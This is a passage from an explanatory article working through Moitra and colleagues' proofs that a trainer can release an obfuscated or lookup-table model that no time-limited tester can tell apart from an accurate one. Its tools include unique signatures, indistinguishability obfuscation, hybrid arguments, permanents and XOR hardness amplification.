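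These inputs get very long. If x has 100 bits, there are 10,000 matrices, which take up about 50 million bits (about 6 megabytes), and every input contains a complete copy of them. It also contains 10,000 signatures, each on a 114-bit message. The input's length is still polynomial in the length of x, which is enough for the theorem.

One signature on x itself would stop anyone from making new inputs. Moitra and colleagues sign hashes of many lengths instead because their proof has to go through the possible signatures one by one, and short hashes have few possible values.

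### Who can make inputs and who can only check them

The key holder can draw any number of inputs by repeating the five steps. Since x is uniformly random and determines the rest of the input, all 2^n′ valid inputs are equally likely.

Anyone who has seen one valid input knows the public key and the matrices, because the input contains them, and can then check any other string. They read x from the beginning of the string, compare its key and matrices with the ones they know, compute the hashes of x, and verify the n′² signatures on those hashes. The string is valid if the key and matrices match, all the signatures are correct, and only zeros follow.

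The tester still cannot make a new input. He can choose a fresh x and calculate its hashes, but he also has to sign them. He can copy some of the signatures from his training examples. A one-bit hash has only two possible values, so the examples probably contain signatures for both under each one-row matrix. But under some matrix with more rows, the new string will almost certainly have a hash that no training string shares, and he would have to forge the signature on it.

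### A task with a trivial answer

The correct label of every valid input is 1, so the tester could solve the task with a program that always returns 1 and doesn't need the trainer's model. Moitra and colleagues admit that the target is trivial to learn, but claim that it is hard to determine whether a given program computes it.

The correct label is 1 for every valid input, and the tester knows this. He only has to find out whether a model ever returns 0 on a valid input. A bad model does so on half of all valid inputs, and any one of them would be enough to expose it. But the tester has only the inputs in the training set, and the bad model returns 1 on all of those. The trivial target makes the negative result stronger, because spoofing succeeds even against a tester who knows every correct label.

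A constant label also makes it easy for the trainer to produce a fully accurate model from labelled samples alone, which the definition of strong spoofing requires half the time. On a difficult task, an honest person with the same samples might be unable to do that. When every label is 1, the trainer can write down the accurate model immediately.

Moitra and colleagues state the argument for any two suitably obfuscated programs that take valid inputs and agree on the training set, so the labels need not be constant. A trainer who knew how to compute more interesting labels could therefore hide whether the released program computes them or only reproduces them on the training set. The construction does not cover tasks that the trainer cannot solve, because the trainer must know how to compute the labels.

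### The bad function

To bring the spoofed model's accuracy to exactly one half, it has to return 1 on some inputs outside the training set. Moitra and colleagues choose them by reading x as a binary number and starting from zero. Let T be the set of strings x in the training examples. The bad function returns 1 on an input with the string x if either of these holds:

- x is in T, or
- the numbers from 0 to x, together with the members of T, make up at most half of all strings, that is, at most 2 to the power n′ − 1.

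On all other valid inputs it returns 0.

Suppose n′ = 4, so there are sixteen strings, numbered 0 to 15, and half of them is eight. Suppose also that the training strings are 3, 9 and 14. For x = 5, the set to count is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 14. It has eight members, so the function returns 1. For x = 6, the set also includes 6, which brings it to nine members, so the function returns 0.

| x | Size of the set {0, …, x} together with T | In T? | Output |
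|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | yes | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 7 and 8 | no | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 9 to 11 | no | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | yes | 1 |
| 10 to 13 | 12 to 15 | no | 0 |
| 14 | 15 | yes | 1 |
| 15 | 16 | no | 0 |

The function returns 1 on eight of the sixteen strings (0 to 5, 9 and 14). It is right on only five of the thirteen strings outside the training set. This is well below half only because the training set makes up such a large part of this small example.

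The set always reaches exactly half of all strings, provided that T is not empty and contains at most half of them. Raising x by one adds one member, or none if the new x is already in T, so the set's size can't skip the halfway mark. A program can compute this size without listing the set, by adding x + 1 to the number of training strings above x. For x = 5 this gives 6 + 2 = 8. The bad function is in effect the old lookup table with a cut-off number added. In the example, it returns 1 if its input is at most 5 or appears in the table.

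A program for this function must also handle invalid strings. If it looked only at x and ignored the signatures, the tester could take the training example for 9, change only the 9 to an 11, and enter the result. The program would return 0, and the tester would know it was the bad one. Moitra and colleagues therefore make both the accurate and the bad program check the whole input first and return a third value, null, if it is invalid. The altered example still contains the signatures for the hashes of 9. Under the matrix used earlier, the hash of 9 is 00 and the hash of 11 is 11, so the signature is wrong and both programs return null.

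### What the trainer does

The trainer receives the training examples and carries out these steps:

1. Read the public key and the matrices off any one of the examples, and the string x off each of them.
2. Toss a coin.
3. On heads, write the accurate program, which checks its input and returns 1 if it is valid and null if not. On tails, write the bad program, which makes the same check but returns the value of the bad function on valid inputs.
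4. Pad the program to a fixed length and a fixed running time.
5. Obfuscate it and release the result.

(If the training set contains more than a quarter of all valid inputs, the algorithm skips all this and returns a program that always answers 1. For a training set of polynomial size, this can happen only when n is small.)

Without padding, the bad program would be longer than the accurate one and probably slower, because it also contains the training strings and a cut-off rule. To equalize running time, the trainer sets a number of steps that no program of this kind exceeds and has each one answer only after that many steps. To equalize length, the trainer pads the code to the length of the longest such program.

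Moitra and colleagues write, pad and obfuscate the program with a single tool, which they call a *censored function obfuscator*. It takes the training set, the result of the coin toss, a hash length m and, for each of the n′ matrices that produce hashes of this length, a list of permitted hash values. The resulting program returns null on any valid input with a hash that is not on the list for its matrix. An additional setting can make the permission for a single hash value depend on one bit of the signature on it.

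The trainer does not use this censorship. It puts every possible hash value on every list, so it releases either the full accurate program or the full bad one. But the proof compares these two programs with censored versions of themselves, which requires all versions to have the same length and running time. The trainer must therefore pad the program it releases to the maximum length and running time of any version, censored or uncensored.

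The algorithm sets m to the base-2 logarithm of the number of training examples, rounded up, plus 2. For 1,000 examples, m is 12 and each list has room for 4,096 hash values. In general, a list has room for fewer than eight hash values per training example, so the family's maximum length and running time remain polynomial. If efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, it follows almost directly that a censored function obfuscator exists too.

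The trainer never signs anything. The program has to recognise valid inputs, but the public key is enough for that, because whoever enters an input supplies the signatures with it. The trainer also knows which strings x a bad model will label wrongly. In the small example, they are 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15. But to demonstrate even one of these errors, the trainer would have to write out the complete input, including its signatures, and, like anyone else, would need the private key to do so.

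## Why no efficient tester can tell the two programs apart

Moitra and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can judge, noticeably better than by guessing, whether he has received the accurate program or the bad one, because anyone who had such a tester could use him to forge signatures. The proof covers testers who try to catch the trainer from clues in the code, as well as those who look for a valid input on which the released program fails.

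The argument imagines a forger who has only the public key but may request signatures on messages other than the one she forges, as the definition of a secure signature scheme allows. She first makes her own training set by drawing the matrices and strings at random, as the task prescribes, and requesting the signatures that belong in each input. If the strings have 128 bits, each input contains 128² = 16,384 signatures, so 1,000 training examples require at most about 16 million requests. Her training set has exactly the same distribution as a real one, so the tester does equally well on it.

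She can now write any program, obfuscate it, give it to the tester with the training set and note his verdict. She doesn't need to know how he reaches it, so the proof covers every efficient method of inspection, including those nobody has invented yet.

### Reading a signature bit by bit

We start with any program on the valid inputs and pick a message whose signature appears in none of the training examples. We then change the program so that it returns null on every input that carries this signature, and leave its other answers alone. We call the original program *open* and the changed one *blocked*. They can disagree on valid inputs, so the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) does not cover them. Suppose that, over many obfuscated copies, the tester answers "accurate" 70 per cent of the time for the open program and 40 per cent for the blocked one.

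For each position j in the signature, the forger writes another program, called a *probe*. The probe gives the same answer as the open program unless the input carries the signature and bit j of the signature is 0, in which case it returns null.

The forger can write this without knowing the signature. The probe needs bit j only when the input contains the signature, and it can then read the bit from the input. It can recognise such an input without the private key by calculating the hash and checking the signatures with the public key.

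Bit j is the same in every input that carries the signature, so the probe agrees with the open program on every input if the bit is 1, and with the blocked program if it is 0. Provided that all the programs have the same length and running time, iO guarantees that the tester can't react noticeably differently to the obfuscated probe than to the obfuscated program it matches. So if he answers "accurate" for about 70 per cent of the obfuscated probes, bit j is 1, and if he does so for about 40 per cent, it is 0.

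In the small RSA example, the signature on the message represented by 4 was 16, which is 010000 in six bits. The probe for the second bit matches the open program, and the other five match the blocked one. The forger therefore sees rates of about 40, 70, 40, 40, 40 and 40 per cent and reads off 010000, which gives her a signature on the message without the private key.

This works only if the signature is unique. Suppose the same message also had the valid signature 7, or 000111. Some valid inputs would then contain 16 and others 7. The probe for the second bit would answer normally on inputs with 16 and return null on inputs with 7, so it would match neither the open nor the blocked program. The iO guarantee would not apply to it, and the tester's rate could take any value. Even if every probe gave a clear result, the forger might recover some bits from 16 and others from 7, and the combination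 might not be a valid signature.

Lysyanskaya describes a looser definition by Goldwasser and Ostrovsky. Under this definition the signature is unique, but checking it may also require a proof that it is correct, and one signature can have several such proofs. Moitra and colleagues exclude this by requiring that anyone can check a signature without additional information. Otherwise the inputs would also have to contain the proofs, and one random string could belong to many valid inputs.

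Cryptographers also use simpler versions of this step. In *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025), two programs differ at a single hidden point. Anyone who could tell their obfuscated versions apart could find that point, and so reverse a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### Rejecting one hash value at a time

The accurate and the bad program differ in far more than one signature. Moitra and colleagues connect them by a *hybrid argument*, which goes from one object to another through a chain of small changes and shows that nobody can detect any of them. (Fischlin and Mittelbach (2021), in *An Overview of the Hybrid Argument*, give an introduction to the technique.)

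The chain starts from the accurate program, and each new program returns null on one more group of inputs. The inputs in a group are those whose string x has a particular hash value under a particular matrix. The forger rejects only hash values that no training string has under that matrix. All inputs in a group carry the same signature, because the key holder signed the hash value together with the matrix's numbers. Any two neighbouring programs are therefore an open and a blocked program, and anyone who could tell them apart could forge that signature. A second chain does the same, starting from the bad program.

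In the four-bit example, the matrix used earlier, with the rows 1011 and 0110, gives the training strings 3, 9 and 14 the hash values 01, 00 and 00, so the programs can reject strings with the hash values 10 and 11. Suppose that a second matrix has the rows 0101 and 1100, and a third has the rows 0011 and 0100. At the start, the accurate program and the bad program disagree on eight strings: 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15.

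| Matrix | Hash value rejected | Strings that now get null | Strings on which the programs still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1, 6, 8, 15 | 7, 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| First | 11 | 2, 5, 11, 12 | 7, 10, 13 |
| Second | 00 | 0, 13 | 7, 10 |
| Second | 01 | 7, 10 | none |
| Third | 01 | 4 | none |

Both programs now return 1 on the inputs for 3, 9 and 14 and null on everything else. They compute the same function, and the tool that writes them pads every program to the same length and running time, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. Since no change along either chain is detectable, the accurate and the bad program that the chains started from are indistinguishable too. (Two-bit hashes are enough for this example, but the rule that Moitra and colleagues use would call for longer ones.)

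A program must still accept the hash values of the training strings. If it rejected one, it would return null on at least one training example, and the tester would notice immediately. The forger could not use the tester's reaction anyway, because she requested the signatures on those hash values when she built the training set, and a signature she requested does not count as a forgery.

Rejecting one valid input at a time, without any hashing, is simpler and works for programs that differ on few inputs. Boyle, Chung and Pass proved in *On Extractability Obfuscation* that iO hides the difference between two programs if they differ on only polynomially many inputs and nobody can efficiently find any of these. If there is just one such input, they write an intermediate program that behaves like the first program on the lower half of all inputs and like the second on the upper half. This program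 must compute the same function as one of the two, so someone who can tell the two apart can find out which half contains the differing input, then which quarter, and so on down to the input itself. For 128-bit inputs, this takes 128 rounds.

Boyle and colleagues also explain why the method fails when there are too many differing inputs. Each of these inputs might raise the tester's probability of answering "accurate" by the same amount. With strings of 128 bits, the accurate and the bad program disagree on 2¹²⁷ valid inputs, so each increase could be about one part in 10³⁸, too small for any efficient forger to measure. Hashing avoids this problem by grouping inputs. If the hashes have 12 bits, the first change in the chain affects about 2¹¹⁶ valid inputs, but they all carry the same signature.

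### The length of the hashes

The chains are useful only if, as in the example, they end with no valid input left except the training set. This requirement determines the hash length m and explains why its formula adds 2 to the rounded-up base-2 logarithm of the training set's size. With 1,000 examples, m is 12 and there are 4,096 possible hash values.

If a valid input is outside the training set, a random matrix with 12 rows makes its string collide with any given training string with probability 1/4,096. There are 1,000 training strings, so the probability that it collides with at least one of them is at most 1,000/4,096, slightly less than 1/4.

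With 128-bit strings, there are 128 such matrices. The input survives only if its string collides with some training string under every matrix. The matrices are independent, so the probability of this is at most (1/4)¹²⁸, or 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are fewer than 2¹²⁸ other valid inputs, so the probability that at least one of them survives is at most 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

If the formula added only 1 to the logarithm, the bound for each matrix would rise to 1/2. The same calculation would then give 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 1, which guarantees nothing. Adding 3 would make survivors even less likely, but would also double the number of hash values and therefore the length of the chains.

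Each chain has at most 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 steps. The actual number is smaller, because up to 1,000 hash values per matrix belong to training strings and have to stay, but it is at least 396,288. In general, the number of steps is less than eight times the number of training examples times the length of x, so it stays polynomial as long as the size of the training set does.

### Finding the step where the tester reacts

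Suppose the tester answers "accurate" with probability at least 2/3 for the accurate program and at most 1/3 for the bad one. The difference between these probabilities is at least 1/3 on average, but it may vary from one set of keys, matrices and training examples to another. It must be at least 1/6 on at least a sixth of the sets. Otherwise, those sets would add less than 1/6 to the average, because the difference is never more than 1, and the remaining sets would also add less than 1/6, so the average would be below 1/3.

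On such a set, the forger follows the tester's rate along both chains. Where the chains meet, the two programs compute the same function, so the difference is practically zero. Moitra and colleagues use only the fact that it is at most 1/12. The difference must therefore fall by at least 1/12 along the chains, which have at most 2 × 524,288 steps between them. The average drop per step is then at least 1/(24 × 524,288), or 1/12,582,912, so at least one step must lower the difference by at least that much.

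The forger can detect a difference of 1 in 12.6 million by repetition. In Moitra and colleagues' procedure, she obfuscates every program in the two chains many times, using new random choices each time, and counts how often the tester answers "accurate". She does this n × 524,288² times for each program, where n is the length of an input in bits. The matrices alone take up 135 million bits, so each program needs at least 3.7 × 10¹⁹ repetitions. At the decisive step, the count changes by about 3 trillion or more, whereas chance typically shifts a count by about 3 billion.

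The forger can tell from the step's position in the chain which matrix and hash value are involved, and so which message she can sign. Suppose she numbers the steps from 0, starting where only the training set remains, and has the programs accept the hash values in order, one matrix after another. Step 5,000 then concerns the second matrix and the hash value 5,000 − 4,096 = 904. She writes the probes for the signature on this message, repeats the count for each and reads off the bits. The whole procedure produces a forgery with probability about 1/6 or more. Since a secure signature scheme allows an efficient forger only a negligible chance, no such tester exists.

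The forger counts as efficient because the number of repetitions grows only polynomially with n, but in the example she would have to run the tester about 4 × 10²⁵ times. If the tester took a second per program, this would take more than 10¹⁸ years. A signature scheme can therefore easily be secure in practice even though such a forger exists. A faster forger would need fewer repetitions, but still an enormous number. The proof thus establishes that efficient testers fail once n is large enough, but on its own it reveals very little about a model of one fixed size. To get a guarantee for a particular size, a trainer would need signatures that withstand far more computation than the forger needs.

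In another respect, the proof shows more than the theorem claims, because the forger can also use a tester who is right less than two-thirds of the time. If he were right 60 per cent of the time, his two rates would differ by 20 percentage points, and she would only need more repetitions. The same is true of any tester whose advantage over guessing is not negligible. The accurate and the bad program, when suitably obfuscated, are therefore computationally indistinguishable in the full sense.

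### Models that are wrong on every other input

The chains remove every valid input outside the training set, so the bad program's outputs on those inputs don't matter. The trainer could replace the bad program with a simpler one that returns 1 if x is in its table of training strings and 0 on every other valid input. With 1,000 training examples and 2¹²⁸ valid inputs, this simpler program is right on about 3 in 10³⁶ valid inputs. The forger can reduce it in the same way to the program that answers only on the training set, so no efficient tester can tell the simpler program from the accurate one.

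A tester who receives one of these models can't tell whether its accuracy is closer to 0 or to 100 per cent, so he doesn't know whether to reverse its answers. This follows from the method, which works for any two programs that agree on the training set, and not from the theorem itself.

On this artificial task at least, a trainer can also use the method to hide a failure that affects only some inputs. Suppose the trainer writes a program that returns 0 if x starts with 0000 and is not in the table, and 1 on all other valid inputs. The program is right on about fifteen-sixteenths of the distribution and fails on one identifiable group, much like the drug company's model.

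The two programs must give the same answers on invalid strings, because the tester can produce as many of those as he likes. The forger must be able to write both programs herself, so they cannot contain the private key or anything else she could not efficiently compute. They must also stay within the common length and running time to which the trainer pads everything.

### When the proof would fail

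The argument fails if the tester can obtain new valid inputs. If he already has the signature that separates an open program from a blocked one, he can tell them apart by entering an input that contains it, and his success does not help anyone forge the signature. Even one valid input that the trainer never saw can break the argument. The forger would have to keep that input's hash values on the lists, because the tester holds the signatures on them. If the accurate and the bad program disagreed on the input at the start of the chains, they would still disagree on it at the end, and the tester could tell them apart by entering it and looking at the answer.

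A tester who can try new inputs may also never find one on which the two programs differ. Garg, Gentry and colleagues construct such a case in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*, using two programs that contain a public key. If the input is a message with a valid signature, one program returns 0 and the other returns 1. On any other input, both return 0. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ.

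Garg and colleagues then add an obfuscated program that contains the private key. It takes the code of any program up to a certain size, hashes the code, signs the hash, runs the submitted program on the hash and signature, and outputs that program's one-bit answer. Anyone who has this added program can immediately tell the two programs apart, however well they are obfuscated. Yet a user apparently never learns a complete signature, because each run reveals only one bit and changing the submitted code changes the hash that is signed.

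This is evidence against differing-inputs obfuscation, the assumption stronger than iO, at least if it must hold even against someone who has additional information of this kind. The evidence depends on the unproven conjecture that some obfuscator can keep the signatures inside the added program secret. Garg and colleagues think differing-inputs obfuscation may still be a reasonable assumption in specific cases, but their example is a good reason to prefer a proof that needs only iO.

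The key holder could also let others check models by publishing a similar obfuscated program that makes a new valid input internally, runs a submitted model on it and reveals only the answer. A tester could submit many slightly altered copies of a model, so that each is run on a different input. A model that is right half the time would return 0 about half the time, while an accurate one would always return 1. The proof does not rule out this tester, because the forger lacks the private key and so could not supply the program.

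The argument also fails if the training set is too large for the range of hash values. Suppose the trainer kept 12-bit hashes but had 10,000 examples instead of 1,000. The training strings would then cover about 91 per cent of the 4,096 hash values under each matrix. Roughly one in 115,000 of the other valid inputs would collide with some training string under all 128 matrices, leaving about 3 × 10³³ of them at the end of the chains. The accurate and the bad program would still disagree on many of these, so iO would not apply.

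Longer hashes solve this only if the training set has polynomial size. If the number of examples grows exponentially with the length of x, so does the number of steps. The forger may then have to detect an exponentially small change, in which case she would no longer be efficient. The theorem would then be unproven for such training sets, but that would not give the tester a way to catch the trainer.

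A tester could tell the two programs apart if the signature scheme were insecure. Attema, Gervasoni and colleagues (2021) note that a full-scale quantum computer can compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time. A tester with such a computer could therefore work out the private key in Lysyanskaya's scheme, make any number of valid inputs and measure the model's accuracy on them.

The argument relies on iO at each probe, which must be indistinguishable from the program it matches, and at the point where the two chains meet. If somebody broke the obfuscator, the forger might misread the bits, and the two programs at the end of the chains might be distinguishable even though they compute the same function. The bad program's code might then reveal its cut-off rule, for instance. However, an attack breaks iO if it can distinguish just one contrived pair of equivalent programs, and such an attack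 might not work on the pair that the trainer uses. The trainer could also switch to a different obfuscator, if a secure one exists.

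## A version that needs no cryptographic assumption

Nobody has proved that secure obfuscators or unique signature schemes exist, so the theorem on strong spoofing might not apply to any model. Moitra and colleagues also proved a theorem that doesn't assume that either exists. Its model is a lookup table, which the tester can read in full, but he still cannot judge its accuracy because he doesn't have enough time to compute the correct labels. The theorem establishes only *weak spoofing*, which fools fewer testers.

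### How weak spoofing differs from strong spoofing

Weak spoofing only has to fool testers, including randomised ones, that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. The limit is chosen first, and the task and the trainer may depend on it. For example, a trainer that fools testers limited to n² steps may itself take n⁴⁰ steps. A tester with n⁵⁰ steps may catch this trainer, but by the theorem there is another task and a slower trainer that fool that tester too. As in the strong version, the number of training examples can be any fixed power of n.

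The definition is also looser in two other ways. First, the model must still be right on every training example, but its accuracy only has to approach 1 or 1/2 as n grows, and the probability of each case may differ slightly from 1/2. Second, a tester within the limit only has to fail at infinitely many input lengths, which may differ from one tester to another. For example, a tester who succeeds at every length except the powers of two counts as failing.

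### Why some loss is unavoidable

A proof of strong spoofing without assumptions would settle the famous open problem of whether PSPACE is larger than P. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger.

Moitra and colleagues point out that if P equalled PSPACE, an efficient tester could always estimate how well a model generalises. Suppose a tester has limited memory and unlimited time. He knows the public procedure that generates the task and the training set, so he can run it with every possible sequence of random choices. Among the runs that produce the training set he holds, he counts how often the model agrees with the correct labels. This takes exponentially many runs, but he can reuse his memory, so he needs only enough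 for one run and a few counters. If P equalled PSPACE, a polynomial-time algorithm could reach the same result.

So anyone who proved strong spoofing without assumptions would also prove that P and PSPACE differ. A fixed time limit avoids this difficulty, because complexity theorists have already proved that some problems can be solved in polynomial time but not within n² steps.

### A table that anyone can read

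In this construction, a few bits near the beginning of each input form an index, and the correct label depends only on the index. A 20-bit index has 1,048,576 possible values, and the model is a table with one label for each.

The trainer tosses a coin. On heads, it computes the correct label for every index and publishes the table. On tails, it copies the training set's labels into the table and fills each remaining entry by tossing a coin. Both tables have the same length, and the model looks up its answer in the same way, so the trainer does not need to pad or obfuscate anything.

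The papaya lookup table could be detected because it stored the training examples and had a separate rule for making up the other labels. The new table, whether correct or spoofed, has an entry for every index. The tester can confirm that the entries covered by the training set are right, but to judge any other entry, he would have to compute the correct label himself.

He can easily make new valid inputs, unlike in the strong construction, but he can't label them. This is closer to the drug company's case, where labels are scarce and inputs are not. The resemblance is limited, since a faster computer would not reveal how a patient responds to a drug.

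The construction works if no tester can distinguish the correct table from random bits within the time limit. No tester can then distinguish the spoofed table from random bits either. If one could, someone holding either the correct table or a random one could find out which it was by replacing the entries outside a sample with coin tosses and giving the result to that tester. Since the correct and spoofed tables both look random to every tester, no tester can tell them apart.

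A cryptographic pseudorandom generator would provide such a table, but its security has to hold against testers that run much longer than the generator. Here the trainer may run much longer than the tester, which makes an unconditional proof possible.

### The permanent of a matrix

The proof uses the *permanent*, a number that can be calculated for any square table of numbers (a square matrix). Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The better-known determinant subtracts the second product and gives −2.

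A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. A shortcut computes the determinant in roughly n³ operations, but nobody knows a comparable one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that computing permanents is at least as hard as counting the inputs on which an efficient program returns 1.

No one knows whether an efficient algorithm for the permanent exists, even a randomised one. Moitra and colleagues therefore construct two trainers, one that works if such an algorithm exists and one that works if it doesn't. The theorem holds in either case. The proof does not establish which trainer succeeds, though most complexity theorists would expect it to be the second.

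### If permanents are easy to compute

By Valiant's result, a trainer with a fast algorithm for permanents can also count the sequences of coin tosses that make a randomised program output 1 on a given input. Dividing this count by the total number of possible sequences gives the exact probability that the program outputs 1. The trainer uses these probabilities to choose labels that every program on a list fails to predict.

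The list contains every program that fits into ln(ln n) bits, and each may run somewhat longer than the tester's limit. It grows extremely slowly as n increases, but it eventually includes every program.

The trainer needs a family of tables, one for each of polynomially many keys. Each program on the list is given a key and the table's earlier entries, and predicts the next entry. Its running score goes up by 1/4 for a right prediction and down by 1/4 for a wrong one. The change is smaller for a less certain prediction and zero for a fair coin toss. For each key in turn, the procedure chooses the label that makes the sum of the squared scores smaller.

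Suppose two programs have scores of 1/2 and −1/4, and both are certain to predict 1. If the label is 1, the scores become 3/4 and 0, and their squares add up to 9/16. If the label is 0, the scores become 1/4 and −1/2, and their squares add up to 5/16, so the procedure chooses 0.

Each choice raises the sum of squares by at most 1/16 per program. With ten programs and a million keys, the sum is at most 625,000, so no score can exceed 791. A program that was always right would have scored 250,000, while a program with a score of 791 was right about 50.16 per cent of the time. Since no listed program can predict the next entry noticeably better than this, a hybrid argument along the entries shows that the table of a random key looks random to these programs.

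The task uses the table of one random, secret key. The trainer goes through all the keys and picks one at random from those whose tables fit every training example. It may pick the wrong key, so the good model's accuracy only approaches 1, but the resulting table will be nearly right. A table that differed from the correct one in 9 per cent of its entries would fit 65,536 examples with a probability of less than 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰.

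The probabilities must be exact because the labeling process and the trainer compute the tables separately and have to get the same result. If they estimated the probabilities by running each program many times, their estimates would differ slightly, and they might choose different labels when the two possible sums of squares were almost equal.

### If permanents are hard to compute

In this case the labels come from permanents themselves. The matrices must be large enough that the tester can't compute their permanents within his limit, but small enough that the trainer can. Nobody knows the right size in advance, because nobody knows how fast the best algorithm is, so the trainer searches for it. (To keep the numbers small, it takes all permanents modulo a prime no larger than n.)

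The permanent of an m × m matrix follows from m permanents of size m − 1. Multiply each entry in the first row by the permanent of what is left after deleting that entry's row and column, and add up the results. Starting with 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanent is their only entry, the trainer does the following for each larger size m:

1. Compute the permanents of many random m × m matrices from smaller permanents, using the method found for the previous size.
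2. Give these examples to every program on a list of short programs, and test whether any of them can compute other m × m permanents within a fixed number of steps.
3. If one can, adopt it as the method for size m and move on to the next size.
4. If none can, stop.

At the size where the search stops, the trainer can still compute permanents, because each one requires only m permanents of the size below, for which it has a fast method. If it applied the row rule all the way down to 1 × 1 matrices, the work would grow like m × (m − 1) × (m − 2) × … × 1. The programs receive examples because the tester also has some information about permanents from the training labels.

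The trainer tests a program using the row rule and the fact that, for m × m matrices M and M′, the permanent of M + iM′ is a polynomial of degree m in i. For example, let M be the matrix with permanent 10, and let M′ have the rows 1, 0 and 0, 1. The permanent is then quadratic in i, and for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3 it is 10, 16, 24 and 34. The values a, b, c and d of any quadratic at four consecutive integers satisfy a − 3b + 3c − d = 0, and here 10 − 3 × 16 + 3 × 24 − 34 = 0. If a program's answers violate this equation, at least one of them is wrong.

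The same equation can correct a program that fails on M. The last three values alone give 3 × 16 − 3 × 24 + 34 = 10. If M′ is random, then M + M′, M + 2M′ and M + 3M′ are each random too, modulo a large enough prime. A program that errs on 1 per cent of random matrices will therefore get all three right at least 97 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other choices of M′ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. So if a fast program is nearly always right on random matrices, there is also a fast program that works for every matrix. It follows that if some matrices of a given size are too hard for the tester, a noticeable share of random ones are too.

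The trainer gives up the search when the matrices become larger than the fifth root of n. If it gave up at all large n for every prime, the methods it had found for the different primes would together give an efficient algorithm for permanents of every size, contrary to the assumption. But it may give up over long stretches of n, and the tester may succeed there, so the theorem guarantees failure only at infinitely many lengths. If permanents are easy, every tester within the limit fails at all sufficiently large n.

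### Combining permanents until guessing is useless

When the search stops, a fast program may still compute most permanents correctly. The proof only guarantees that it errs on about 1/(200m) of random matrices, which is one in 1,800 if m is 9. A tester who could compute labels this accurately would easily recognise a spoofed table.

Moitra and colleagues therefore make each label depend on many permanents. They take one bit from each of n^¼ permanents and combine the bits by *XOR*, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A single wrong bit reverses the result. Suppose a tester guesses each bit correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The tester then gets the XOR of 16 bits right with probability 1/2 + 0.8¹⁶/2, or about 51.4 per cent. With 64 bits, the advantage over random guessing falls to about 3 in ten million. This is called *hardness amplification*,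 and the statement that it works is Andrew Yao's XOR lemma.

The calculation covers only testers who guess the bits one by one, and there might be a better way to find the XOR. *Average-Case Complexity* presents a proof by Russell Impagliazzo that also covers other efficient methods. If a function is slightly hard to compute on average, it has a set of inputs, called its *hard core*, on which efficient programs do hardly better than chance. If the hard core contains a tenth of all inputs, the probability that 64 random inputs all miss it is about 0.1 per cent. If at least one input falls in the hard core, the function's value on that input is practically a coin toss for the tester, and so is the XOR.

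This argument allows for programs that receive extra information for each input length without having to compute it. The spoofing proof needs a version without such help, because its search covers only programs that have to work everything out from the examples. It takes this from Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues (2008), in *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems*. They start with a program that receives a list of k inputs and gets the function's values on all of them right for a small share ε of lists. From it they build a program for single inputs:

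1. Run the given program on a random list, and keep half of the list together with the program's answers.
2. To find the value for a new input x, run the program on random lists that contain both the kept half and x.
3. As soon as its answers on the kept half are the same as before, return its answer for x.

Earlier methods needed correct values for comparison. This one uses the program's own earlier answers instead. Those answers may be wrong, but with probability roughly ε they are good enough that the new program errs on only about log(1/ε)/k of all inputs.

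Impagliazzo and colleagues extend the result to XOR. They turn a program with accuracy 1/2 + ε into a list of about 1/ε² programs, at least one of which computes single values almost perfectly. In their proof, Moitra and colleagues test these programs on matrices with known permanents and keep the first that makes no mistakes. So if a tester could guess the labels even slightly better than chance, there would be a fast program for permanents at the size where the search found none.

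A tester who recognises spoofed tables can also be used to guess labels. If correcting a spoofed table's 1,048,576 entries one after another raises the tester's probability of answering "accurate" by 1/3, each correction raises it by an average of one part in 3.1 million. To guess an unknown label, a guesser puts its matrices at a random place in the table, with correct labels before that place and random ones after it, except where the training set fixes them. The guesser chooses the unknown label by tossing a coin, shows the table to the tester, and keeps the label if he answers "accurate" or reverses it if he doesn't. The probability that the result is right exceeds one half by about one part in 3.1 million on average. Once n is large enough, this advantage is more than the amplified labels allow.

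### One size worked through

Let n be 65,536, or 2¹⁶, and let there be as many training examples. If permanents are hard, the index has (1 + ¼) × 16 = 20 bits, so the table has 1,048,576 entries, sixteen for every example. Some examples share an index, so together they cover only about 63,500 entries, or 6 per cent. The spoofed table is right on these and on about half of the rest, which makes about 53 per cent. As n grows, the covered share shrinks and the accuracy approaches one half:

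| Input length and number of examples | Entries in the table | Share covered | Accuracy of the spoofed table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 2²⁰ | 6.1% | 53.0% |
| 2²⁴ | 2³⁰ | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2⁵⁰ | 0.1% | 50.05% |

At n = 65,536, each label is the XOR of 16 bits from 16 matrices. The trainer needs these matrices, so every input also contains the matrices for several randomly chosen entries. The table must be small enough that the whole training set includes the matrices for practically every entry, which is why the index length uses only the extra quarter. If permanents are easy to compute, the inputs don't need to contain matrices, and the table can have about 4.3 billion entries at this n. The spoofed table is then right on 50.0008 per cent of them.

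The tester also reads the matrices, so he knows which calculation would expose the trainer. He could choose ten entries that the training set doesn't cover, compute their 160 permanents and compare the results with the table. A spoofed table would almost certainly fail this check. The check takes more computing time than the tester's limit allows, though he could easily run it if he had as much time as the trainer.

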